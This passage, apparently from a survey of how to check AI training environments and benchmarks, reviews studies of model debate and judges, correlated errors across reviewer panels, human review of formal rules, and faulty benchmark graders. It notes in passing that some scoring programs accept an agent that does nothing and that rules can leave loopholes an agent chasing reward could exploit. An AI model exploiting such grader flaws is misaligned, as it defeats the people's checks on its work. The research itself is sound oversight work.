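In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both people and models as judges. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known area of science or technology, and another argued for a false one, with three turns each. The judges chose which statement they thought was true before and after reading the debate. The five experiments included 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic.

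Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy didn't improve. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

This doesn't show that people are better judges. Even after debate, they were right less often than any of the five larger models, though the comparison is unfair because half of the people started with a false belief. When Carro and colleagues instructed the larger models to hold true or false beliefs in equal numbers, the models' accuracy after debate was between 51% and 61%, about the same as the people's.

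Panels of seven model judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, because judges tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. Under that requirement, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. But when seven judges were drawn from different models, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

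The judges in these experiments could not check the debaters' facts. Someone judging environment rules can run the program, so debate may work better there than it did in the experiments.

### Debates about errors

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, included a task closer to rule checking. GPT-4 had written maths word problems to meet a list of requirements, and other models had to say whether each one contained a mistake. As in rule checking, the models compared a generated text with a specification, but a maths problem is short and has no actions or states. In the other two tasks, the models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's judgements about whether evidence supported a claim and whether a question had an answer.

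The researchers compared three kinds of debate, each with two debaters. In competitive debate, one model argued that there was a mistake, the other that there wasn't, and a judge chose between them. In consensus debate, the models revised their answers to reach agreement. In collaborative debate, the models were told to add missing evidence and accept each other's correct points, and software checked that their quotations were exact.

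The score, F₂, combines precision (the share of reported mistakes that are real) with recall (the share of real mistakes that the checker finds), and gives more weight to recall:

F₂ = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

These are the average scores over ten runs, multiplied by 100, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as debaters:

| Method | Maths problems | Average of all three tasks |
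|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 89.1 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 87.1 | 77.3 |
| Competitive debate | 76.8 | 62.1 |
| Consensus debate | 89.6 | 82.1 |
| Collaborative debate | 89.5 | 83.5 |

Competitive debate did much worse than either model alone. Debaters on the wrong side misread the requirements or made up evidence, and their confident tone misled the judge. When GPT-4o-mini debated DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the average score in a single run fell to 24.9. In consensus debates, a strong model often gave up a correct answer to agree with a weaker model.

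Collaborative debate was the best method on average, but on the maths problems, the task most like rule checking, it scored only 0.4 points higher than GPT-4o-mini, which is less than the typical variation between runs.

F₂ also makes the models look better than they are, because it barely penalises false alarms. In a separate single run, GPT-4o-mini's scores imply that it found about 98% of the flawed maths problems, but that a third of the problems it rejected were sound. If 60% of the problems were flawed, a checker that rejected every problem would have an F₂ score of 88. The human scores in the same table imply that people found about 82% of the flawed problems and almost never rejected a sound one. For environment rules, false alarms matter because each one can lead to an unnecessary repair that breaks a correct rule.

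*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies to Enhance Requirements Engineering with Large Language Models* (Oriol, Motger and colleagues, 2025) used real software specifications but a simpler task. Its system sorted 621 requirements into functional ones, which describe what the software does, and non-functional ones, which cover qualities such as speed and security. Two copies of GPT-4o each argued for a different label, and a third decided.

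| Method | Accuracy | F₁ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.6% | 0.726 | €0.43 |
| Two arguments and a judge | 81.6% | 0.835 | €6.98 |
| The same, with one round of replies | 82.5% | 0.841 | €14.41 |

F₁ is like F₂ but gives precision and recall equal weight. Nearly all the improvement came before the debaters had read each other's arguments. The round of replies doubled the cost and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Even the first gain may have little to do with debate, because the single model wrote only about 14 tokens (words or parts of words) per requirement, enough for a label but not much reasoning, while the debaters and judge together wrote about 730. Oriol and colleagues didn't test a model working alone that reasoned at similar length.

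The labeling task also doesn't involve finding faults. "The door opens without a key" is a functional requirement whether or not the designer wants it, so a system could label every requirement correctly without detecting any wrong or missing rules.

### Votes and evidence

If replies add so little, the models could review the rules separately and vote instead. Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, tested this on maths, science, general knowledge and programming questions. A model wrote 16 answers to each question. Verifiers then approved or rejected every answer, and the answer with the most approvals won. Each verifier had its own model, aspect to check and way of working.

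For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the verifiers raised accuracy in maths to 66%, compared with 59% for choosing the most common of the 16 answers. For the stronger GPT-4o, the verifiers did slightly worse than the most common answer, with 76.3% compared with 77.3%. In programming, the task most like checking rules in code, the verifiers raised accuracy by one point for Gemini 1.5 Flash and lowered it by three for GPT-4o.

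Choosing the best of 16 answers works only if at least one of them is right. None of the 120 programs in Aguilar Martín's larger experiment contained the missing tiebreak, so a panel would have had no correct program to choose. Lifshitz and colleagues also used questions with known answers to pick the verifiers for each subject, and an invented environment has no such questions.

One of their examples shows a problem with counting approvals. Five verifiers looked at an incorrect maths solution, and three found the mistake. One of the other two had answered without working through the solution. The other's job was to check unit conversions, and it approved the solution because the problem had no units. In a panel for environment rules, a syntax checker would likewise approve a rule that lets a door open without its key, so its vote should count only on syntax. The specialised models that checked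 the synthetic websites avoided this problem by reporting defects instead of voting on each site as a whole.

Majority voting can also discard a correct answer that only one reviewer gave. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, break down the effect of debate compared with voting:

gain = (H × rescued) + (N × discovered) − (V × spoiled)

Here V is the share of cases in which the vote is right, H is the share in which the vote is wrong but at least one model has the right answer, and N is the share in which no model does. The other terms are the fraction of H in which debate rescues the right answer, the fraction of N in which it discovers one, and the fraction of V in which it spoils a correct vote. Suppose the vote is right in 85% of cases, and in another 10% one reviewer is right but outvoted. If debate rescues half of that 10%, discovers nothing new and spoils 5% of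 the correct votes, the gain is 5 − 4.25 = 0.75 percentage points. If it spoils 6%, debate does slightly worse than voting.

Zhao and colleagues tested two small open models on maths, science and other exam questions. Ordinary debate between four agents beat a vote among 20 answers by about three points on average for one model and two points for the other, although voting did better on some tests.

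The researchers then kept the proposed answers fixed and changed only the messages an agent received from the others. Three short messages supporting the correct answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. The models might simply have been conforming, so the researchers also removed the answers from the messages and left only the reasoning. Correct reasoning moved the models further towards the right answer than incorrect reasoning of the same length, so the models were responding partly to the quality of the argument.

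The final verdict should therefore depend on the evidence for each answer as well as on how many models support it. For environment rules, one reviewer with a working counterexample should outweigh four approvals.

### When every reviewer misses the same error

Chen and colleagues' collaborative method starts a debate only if the two models disagree at first. This saves money, but a faulty rule that both models accept never gets debated. How much this matters depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

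Suppose five reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a set of rules. If they miss errors independently, the chance that all five miss the same one is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. But suppose that 20% of the errors are invisible to all of them, perhaps because the request leaves out the same fact for everyone, and that each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3

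But the share that all five miss is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ ≈ 0.20002

or about 20%.

| Number of reviewers | Errors all of them miss, if independent | Errors all of them miss, if 20% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 20.0% |

Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each of them misses 30% of errors either way. The table's figures also apply only if a single objection is enough to stop a rule. If three of the five have to object, even independent reviewers miss 16% of errors. But letting any one reviewer stop a rule also blocks more good rules. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of good rules, five independent reviewers will stop 41% of them.

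Several teams have measured how often models fail on the same items, though none used environment rules. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A reviewer makes a similar judgement when comparing a rule with a request. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, while its best member alone scored 71.8%.

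Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth from the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, φ:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent judges, and the five reviewers with the shared blind spot would be worth 1.5. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable interpretations.

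Maths problems leave less room for interpretation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 of them. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A vote among the models could therefore score at most 94.8%, although a debate might score higher if it led to an answer that no model had given at first. Some of the 17 failures could also be due to mistakes in the answer key.

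*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A debate that weighed evidence well could recover many of the correct answers that the vote missed.

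Using models from different developers seems an obvious remedy, but it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two reviewers accept the same false claim. If each accepts 30% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it simplifies to

both wrong = 0.09 + 0.21ρ

In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests on 15 open models, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. According to the formula, using models from different families lowers the share both accept from 16.6% to 14.5%. The measured share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% in that test and rose slightly in another. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the reviewers' accuracy matters more than their families. Both tests used small classifiers that read the models'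 internal activity, so the figures may differ for written reviews.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. People seem to share fewer of their mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. This is a reason to include a person in a panel, but it doesn't show that people notice the errors in environment rules that models miss.

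The 20% blind spot is an invented figure, and the measured rates of complete failure are closer to 5%. But the questions in those tests included all the information the models needed. When a request leaves out something the designer wanted, every reviewer lacks the same information, so the share of errors they all miss could be much higher.

### Counterexamples that run

One advantage of using debate to check rules is its low cost. In the experiment by Oriol and colleagues, the most expensive version cost about two cents per requirement. Human review of the GroundAct scenarios cost roughly a hundred times as much per item, although each scenario took more work to review than a requirement.

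When rules are written in code, a judge can also demand proof. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), models translated programming-contest problems into formal specifications, and software tested the specifications on official test cases and on "hacks", inputs that people had written to expose faulty solutions. A model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that these tests caught. In a debate over environment rules, the critic could supply this proof by writing such inputs.

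Requiring proof would also reduce the false alarms that occur when any reviewer can block a rule. Each objection would have to include a starting state, a list of actions and the result the critic expects. If the program behaves differently, software can discard the objection before anyone reads it. This check would not remove objections that correctly predict what the program does but mistake intended behavior for an error, as in a world where poison is meant to heal.

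Which side must provide proof depends on the rule. If an action should be impossible, the critic can show that the program allows it, as with the locked door. If a task should be possible, one failed run doesn't prove that it isn't, so the defender should have to produce a sequence of actions that completes it. No honest defender could have produced one for the synthetic shop that couldn't sell a mouse.

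Other methods give the reviewers different information instead of different sides to argue. In *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026), one model translates a formal specification back into English without seeing the original request, and another compares the translation with the request. This keeps the translator from using the request to fill gaps in the specification. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) formalises each request in two languages with different structures and checks whether the results agree. Neither method can restore a rule that the request leaves out.

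Gorbett and colleagues suggest a simple check that needs no reference, which is to ask each reviewer separately whether the agent needs the key to open the door and whether it can open the door without the key. A reviewer who says yes to both must be wrong about one. The check can't catch a reviewer whose answers are consistent but wrong, and many shared errors in their tests were of that kind.

Debate can also help a person choose which rules to check first. If two models agree on 46 of 50 rules, the designer can start with the other four and answer a specific question about each, such as whether the door should need a key. This finds fewer errors when the models make the same ones. If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, the second catches 70% of the errors the first misses, and the designer can find these by looking at where the two disagree. If the reviewers share the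 20% blind spot, the second catches only 29%. The designer would therefore also need to read some of the 46 undisputed rules.

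## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

The usual argument for human review is that a designer who reads the rules can do something no panel of models can. The argument has four steps:

1. An automated check compares the rules with something else, such as recorded games, a rulebook, a list of invariants or another model's opinion.
2. A person or a model wrote that too, and may have forgotten the key.
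3. Checking it takes another comparison, perhaps with the original request, which may have the same gap.
4. The chain ends at what the designer wanted. If the designer never wrote that down, only the designer can confirm it.

Nobody would want certain errors, such as crashes, so software can reject a program that has them without asking anyone. When a rule is omitted or invented, the chain of checks does seem to end with the designer, but that is less conclusive than it appears.

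Designers' intentions are often vague. A designer who asks for a locked door and a key may never have considered whether the agent can drop the key. If a reviewer asks, the designer decides on the spot, and a model might have decided equally well. When the designer does have a definite intention, a model can often guess it, since nearly everyone who puts a key in a room with a locked door wants the key to matter. In Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher's experiment, GLM 5.2 repaired most of the damaged planning rules by guessing this way. Guessing fails in deliberately unusual worlds, such as one where poison heals.

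The reviewer is also rarely the person who had the idea. The graduate students who reviewed the GroundAct scenarios had to infer what each instruction meant from the text, just as a model would. So the argument supports a special role for the designer, not for people in general. Even the designer, who knows the right rule, may not notice a wrong one in 470 lines of code.

### Twenty lines to read and 17 million to check

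Mathematicians recently had to confirm an intention of this kind. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and states that all zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, have a real part of ½, apart from the trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can check every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks as they ran, and all 175,187 files passed.

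Those checks show that the proof establishes the theorem stated in the code, but somebody still has to confirm that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, uses Fermat's last theorem to illustrate the problem. A programmer might write that for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

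The confirmation for the Riemann hypothesis combined people and software. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it carefully, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers then copied it into a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Nobody had to look for the statement among the 17 million lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines for a person to read, including further statements about a related family of functions.

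Even Mathlib's one-sentence definition of the Riemann hypothesis needed correcting. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib's version returns about −0.977 there. The first formal statement of the hypothesis didn't exclude this point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) credits two colleagues, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg, with spotting the omission. The omission was harmless because the arbitrary value isn't zero. If it had been, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

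People eventually notice a false statement because nobody can prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is easier to miss because it is easier to prove, much as loose planning rules make it easier to find a plan. The Xena post describes 290 mathematical results that OpenAI published with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

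The statement is also much harder to read when it depends on new definitions. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The writer of the Xena post had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

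Environment rules are more like those 5,600 lines than like the Riemann hypothesis. Most of the text in a mathematical proof only has to be valid, so software can check it and people can read the short part that defines what is being proved. In an environment, almost any line of the rules can change what the environment is. A designer can still state a few invariants for software to test, such as "the door never opens without the key". But only the designer knows which invariants the environment needs, whereas thousands of mathematicians know what the Riemann hypothesis should say.

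### Judging rules for capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well 62 adults could judge formal rules when they knew what the rules were for. Most participants came from a pool of volunteers at MIT, and the researchers also recruited people from groups that work on formal specification. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with the field.

The rules were in signal temporal logic, which describes how something may behave over time. A simple made-up example is:

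```
G[0,20](distance to red > 1)  and  F[0,30](at the flag)
```

G means "at every moment in the interval" and F means "at some moment in the interval", so the agent must stay more than one square away from the red player for the first 20 steps and be at the flag at some point in the first 30. Suppose the agent loses whenever it comes within one square of red. Most sensible routes to the flag would win, but the rules don't keep the agent safe, because they also allow a route that passes right beside the red player at step 25.

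In the experiment, a blue team on a small grid had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a set of rules, and chose one of three answers. The rules were valid if every plan they allowed would win. They were invalid if no plan could satisfy them, or if some plan they allowed could lose. Participants also rated their confidence. They received $5 plus about 67 cents per correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

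On average, participants got 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. But half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, better than the average participant.

Most of the errors were the dangerous kind, in which people accepted a rule that allowed the blue team to lose. They were usually wrong about such rules, though usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. One winning plan shows that a task is feasible, but checking safety requires looking for a plan that loses. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. Those participants did better overall, but they were students or researchers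 with relevant training and had only two answers to choose from. They too were better at recognising a match than a mismatch.

Familiarity with formal methods helped people score slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28), but it didn't help them recognise their own mistakes. The 13 familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful to anyone relying on their judgement.

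Each rule set appeared in one of three formats: the raw formula, an indented English translation or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy. That is discouraging for Guan and colleagues' plan to let users review planning rules in prose. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, but all of them were short. Siu told MIT News they were equivalent to no more than a paragraph and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

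These rules restricted an agent's movements instead of defining a whole world, and most participants had never done such a task before. Professional reviewers of environments may well do better. But the participants knew exactly what the rules were supposed to guarantee, which reviewers often don't, and they didn't have to notice anything missing from a vague request. In an earlier study that Siu and colleagues cite, students on a course about specification correctly interpreted the symbols of another formal language 89% of the time, but incompletely specified operations only 63% of the time.

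### Making reviewers show their work

The obvious response is to make people work through the rules instead of just reading them. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this with 55 people in *STL*, a follow-up study from the same laboratory. The game was simpler than in the first study, but the rule sets were longer. Each participant judged ten rule sets and had only two possible answers, valid and invalid.

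A control group judged whether the rules were valid without drawing routes, while the other two groups had to draw routes for the agent first. They could call the rules valid only after drawing three routes on which the agent obeyed the rules and won, and invalid only after drawing one on which it obeyed the rules and lost. For one of these two groups, software checked whether each route obeyed the rules.

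| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The extra work roughly doubled the time, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. People were about as accurate on valid rules as on invalid ones, so the bias towards approval did not clearly reappear.

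Drawing routes may not have helped because three winning routes are very weak evidence about whether a losing one exists, just as a few successful playthroughs of the key room are weak evidence about whether the agent needs the key. When the rules were flawed, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to follow them, but had drawn only winning routes.

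One participant had a better method. They imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught, and if the rules left it no way to get caught, they checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. A reviewer of an environment could similarly imagine an agent that pursues the reward and ignores the task. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, and having software generate borderline examples for people to judge. Siu and colleagues had also proposed showing people examples, and asking them to pick the correct rule set from several instead of judging whether a particular one is correct.

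Some evidence suggests that examples help people check formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which turns dangerous driving situations into formulas, describes a tool that displays behaviours a formula allows. The researchers have backgrounds in logic, and still found that the tool helped them notice where a formula differed from what they meant. They were reporting their own experience, not the results of a controlled test.

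People can also avoid reading the rules. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), 27 people taught a robot how to set a table, and the robot inferred the rules from demonstrations and queries. It set the table correctly in every test, even though the inferred rules didn't always match the intended ones exactly (median similarity was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match). This suggests that people can convey an intention quite well through examples, at least for a small and familiar task. But a rule that matters only in an untested situation could still be wrong.

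### Two rules missing from "farmers"

People also leave things out when they write rules. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tests whether models can follow formal rules, using 35 human-written games in GDL, a logic language for describing games to general game-playing programs. In GDL, nothing carries over from one state to the next unless a rule keeps it. For example, if no rule preserves a player's wheat, the wheat is gone after the next move.

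The people who wrote a trading game called "farmers" forgot two such rules, so when a player buys or grows one kind of product, any other kinds the player holds disappear. The game is still playable, which may be why the error survived.

The researchers gave models the rules, a state and the players' moves, and asked for the next state. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was completely correct more than 95% of the time. In "farmers", however, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash answered as if the missing rules were there and let players keep their goods. Software that follows the rules literally makes the goods disappear, so the models' answers counted as wrong.

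The models inferred what the authors had almost certainly intended, which supports the objection that a model can often supply an intention nobody wrote down. But this would make them poor reviewers, because a model that fills a gap while reading may conclude that the rules are complete, and a second model will probably fill the gap the same way.

The researchers then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the rules contained mistakes, and it identified the missing ones. It had the information needed to find the gap, but hadn't reported it while following the rules. Asking specifically about omissions seems like an easy way to improve any automated review. It's unclear how well this works in general, because the researchers tried it on only one game, after they had found the error themselves. They don't say how often the same question leads a model to report errors in games that have none.

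### Tasks that people had already screened

Coding benchmarks provide the best record of what human screening misses, because several teams have rechecked the same tasks. In SWE-bench, an agent reads a description of a problem in a real software project and changes the code to fix it. The description is the specification, and the project's tests are the scoring rule that determines whether the agent succeeded. If the tests require something that isn't in the description, a good solution fails.

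In 2024, OpenAI had people screen 1,699 of these tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The audit found a serious fault in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that rejected working solutions because they didn't use a particular implementation.

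OpenAI looked only at hard tasks, and faulty tasks are harder to solve, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the screened collection was faulty, even if the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't look at were perfect. Finding those 82 took at least 828 separate readings.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes two mistakes that human screeners made repeatedly. Some marked a task as clear when essential information was behind a web link that the agent isn't allowed to open. Others approved tests that required an exact error message the description never gave. The first mistake is easy to make because the reviewer can open the link. An environment reviewer who has seen inside the closet could just as easily forget that the agent can't see inside it.

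The newer SWE-Bench Pro has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) explains that this figure summarises two results for the same 731 public tasks. An automated process flagged 27.4% as broken, and human annotators flagged 34.1%, or about 50 more tasks. Some of these extra tasks may have faults that only people noticed, and others may be false alarms.

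Scoring rules can also be too generous. *Veritas* (2026) ran deliberately wrong answers through the official scoring programs of several benchmarks. In 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the checks that people wrote by hand for each task gave full marks to a correct solution with one block of changes removed. In 24 of 146 tasks in τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the check on the final database accepted an agent that did nothing. In another 33, it rejected that agent but accepted one that got the job almost right.

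Human screening presumably improved the collections, but these results show that a label such as "verified" is no substitute for an error rate. Running a wrong answer through a scoring program takes little effort, and doing so revealed faults that people had overlooked in their own checks.

### Reading everything, sampling, or reading what a model flags

Reviewing simple environments can take little time and money. Two reviewers read each GroundAct scenario for less than three dollars per accepted scenario, and testers spent about ten minutes on each AI GameStore game. In the study by Hurley and colleagues, each judgement took two to four minutes and cost about $2.80 in participant payments. Software tasks need more expensive reviewers. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of larger coding tasks, used five senior engineers to inspect environments and data, and five senior PhD researchers to audit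 the finished tasks.

A designer who can't afford to have people read everything can review a random sample, or only the environments that a model flags as suspicious. Suppose a model has generated 1,000 environments, of which 200 are faulty. A review takes ten minutes, and a reviewer recognises 70% of the faulty environments they read. A model flags 70% of the faulty environments and 10% of the sound ones. If the model and the reviewer make their mistakes independently, and reviewers never reject a sound environment, the results are:

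| What people read | Reviews | Hours | Faulty environments removed | Faulty environments left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 167 | 140 | 60 |
| A random sample of 100 | 100 | 17 | 14 | 186 |
| Flagged environments | 220 | 37 | 98 | 102 |
| Flagged, plus 100 of the others | 320 | 53 | 103 | 97 |

Checking a sample removes few faults, but it lets designers estimate how many the whole collection has. The estimate is too low because reviewers miss some faults, finding 14 where there are about 20. Even if reviewers find no faults in a sample of ten games, as with gg-bench, many of the other games could be faulty. Designers can measure how much their reviewers miss by planting known errors, as Shadarevian and colleagues did to test their software.

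Reviewers who read only the flagged environments remove 70% as many faults as those who read everything, in 22% of the time. But nobody learns what the model missed. Reading 100 of the unflagged environments removes only about five more faults, but the designer would learn from them that dozens more remain.

Full review helps less if people and models find the same faults difficult. In the extreme case, the reviewer recognises all 140 faulty environments that the model flags and none of the 60 it misses. The reviewer's overall rate is still 70%, but reading the 780 environments the model didn't flag uncovers no more faults. Full review is therefore most valuable when the reader knows something the model doesn't, which is more likely of a designer than of a hired reviewer.

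*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an example of flagged review. An automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 tasks, and engineers revised them until about 700 tasks in the collection passed. In a later round, a model and a human auditor compared instructions with tests, and another model examined failed attempts. Engineers examined the 200 tasks flagged in this round, repaired 68, discarded 89 and left 43 unchanged. So at least 157 tasks, about four in five of those flagged in the later round, still had problems after the earlier repairs. In total, the team repaired or removed 66% of the original tasks.

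An automated auditor's flag is less useful to a reviewer if it gives the wrong reason. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* cites a test of automated auditors against faults that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. Counting a fault as found whenever an auditor flagged the task, even for the wrong reason, overstated the share of known faults found by up to 54 percentage points. A reviewer may correctly dismiss the wrong explanation and then approve the task without noticing its actual fault.

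This is less likely when each flag must come with a failing example. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol audited 2,265 training tasks and had to reproduce every suspected error by running code. To show that a task's tests were too strict, for example, a model had to write a different solution that the tests rejected. The audit found that the tests wrongly rejected solutions in 1,091 tasks, almost half. Models from both companies upheld 963 of these verdicts, and models from only one company upheld the other 128.

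Running the code proves that the tests reject a solution, but not that they should accept it. The models made that judgement themselves. A designer could make it instead, by looking at one run in which the agent opens the door without the key and deciding whether that should be possible. This is much easier than what Siu and colleagues asked of their participants, which was to search a rulebook for anything that might go wrong.
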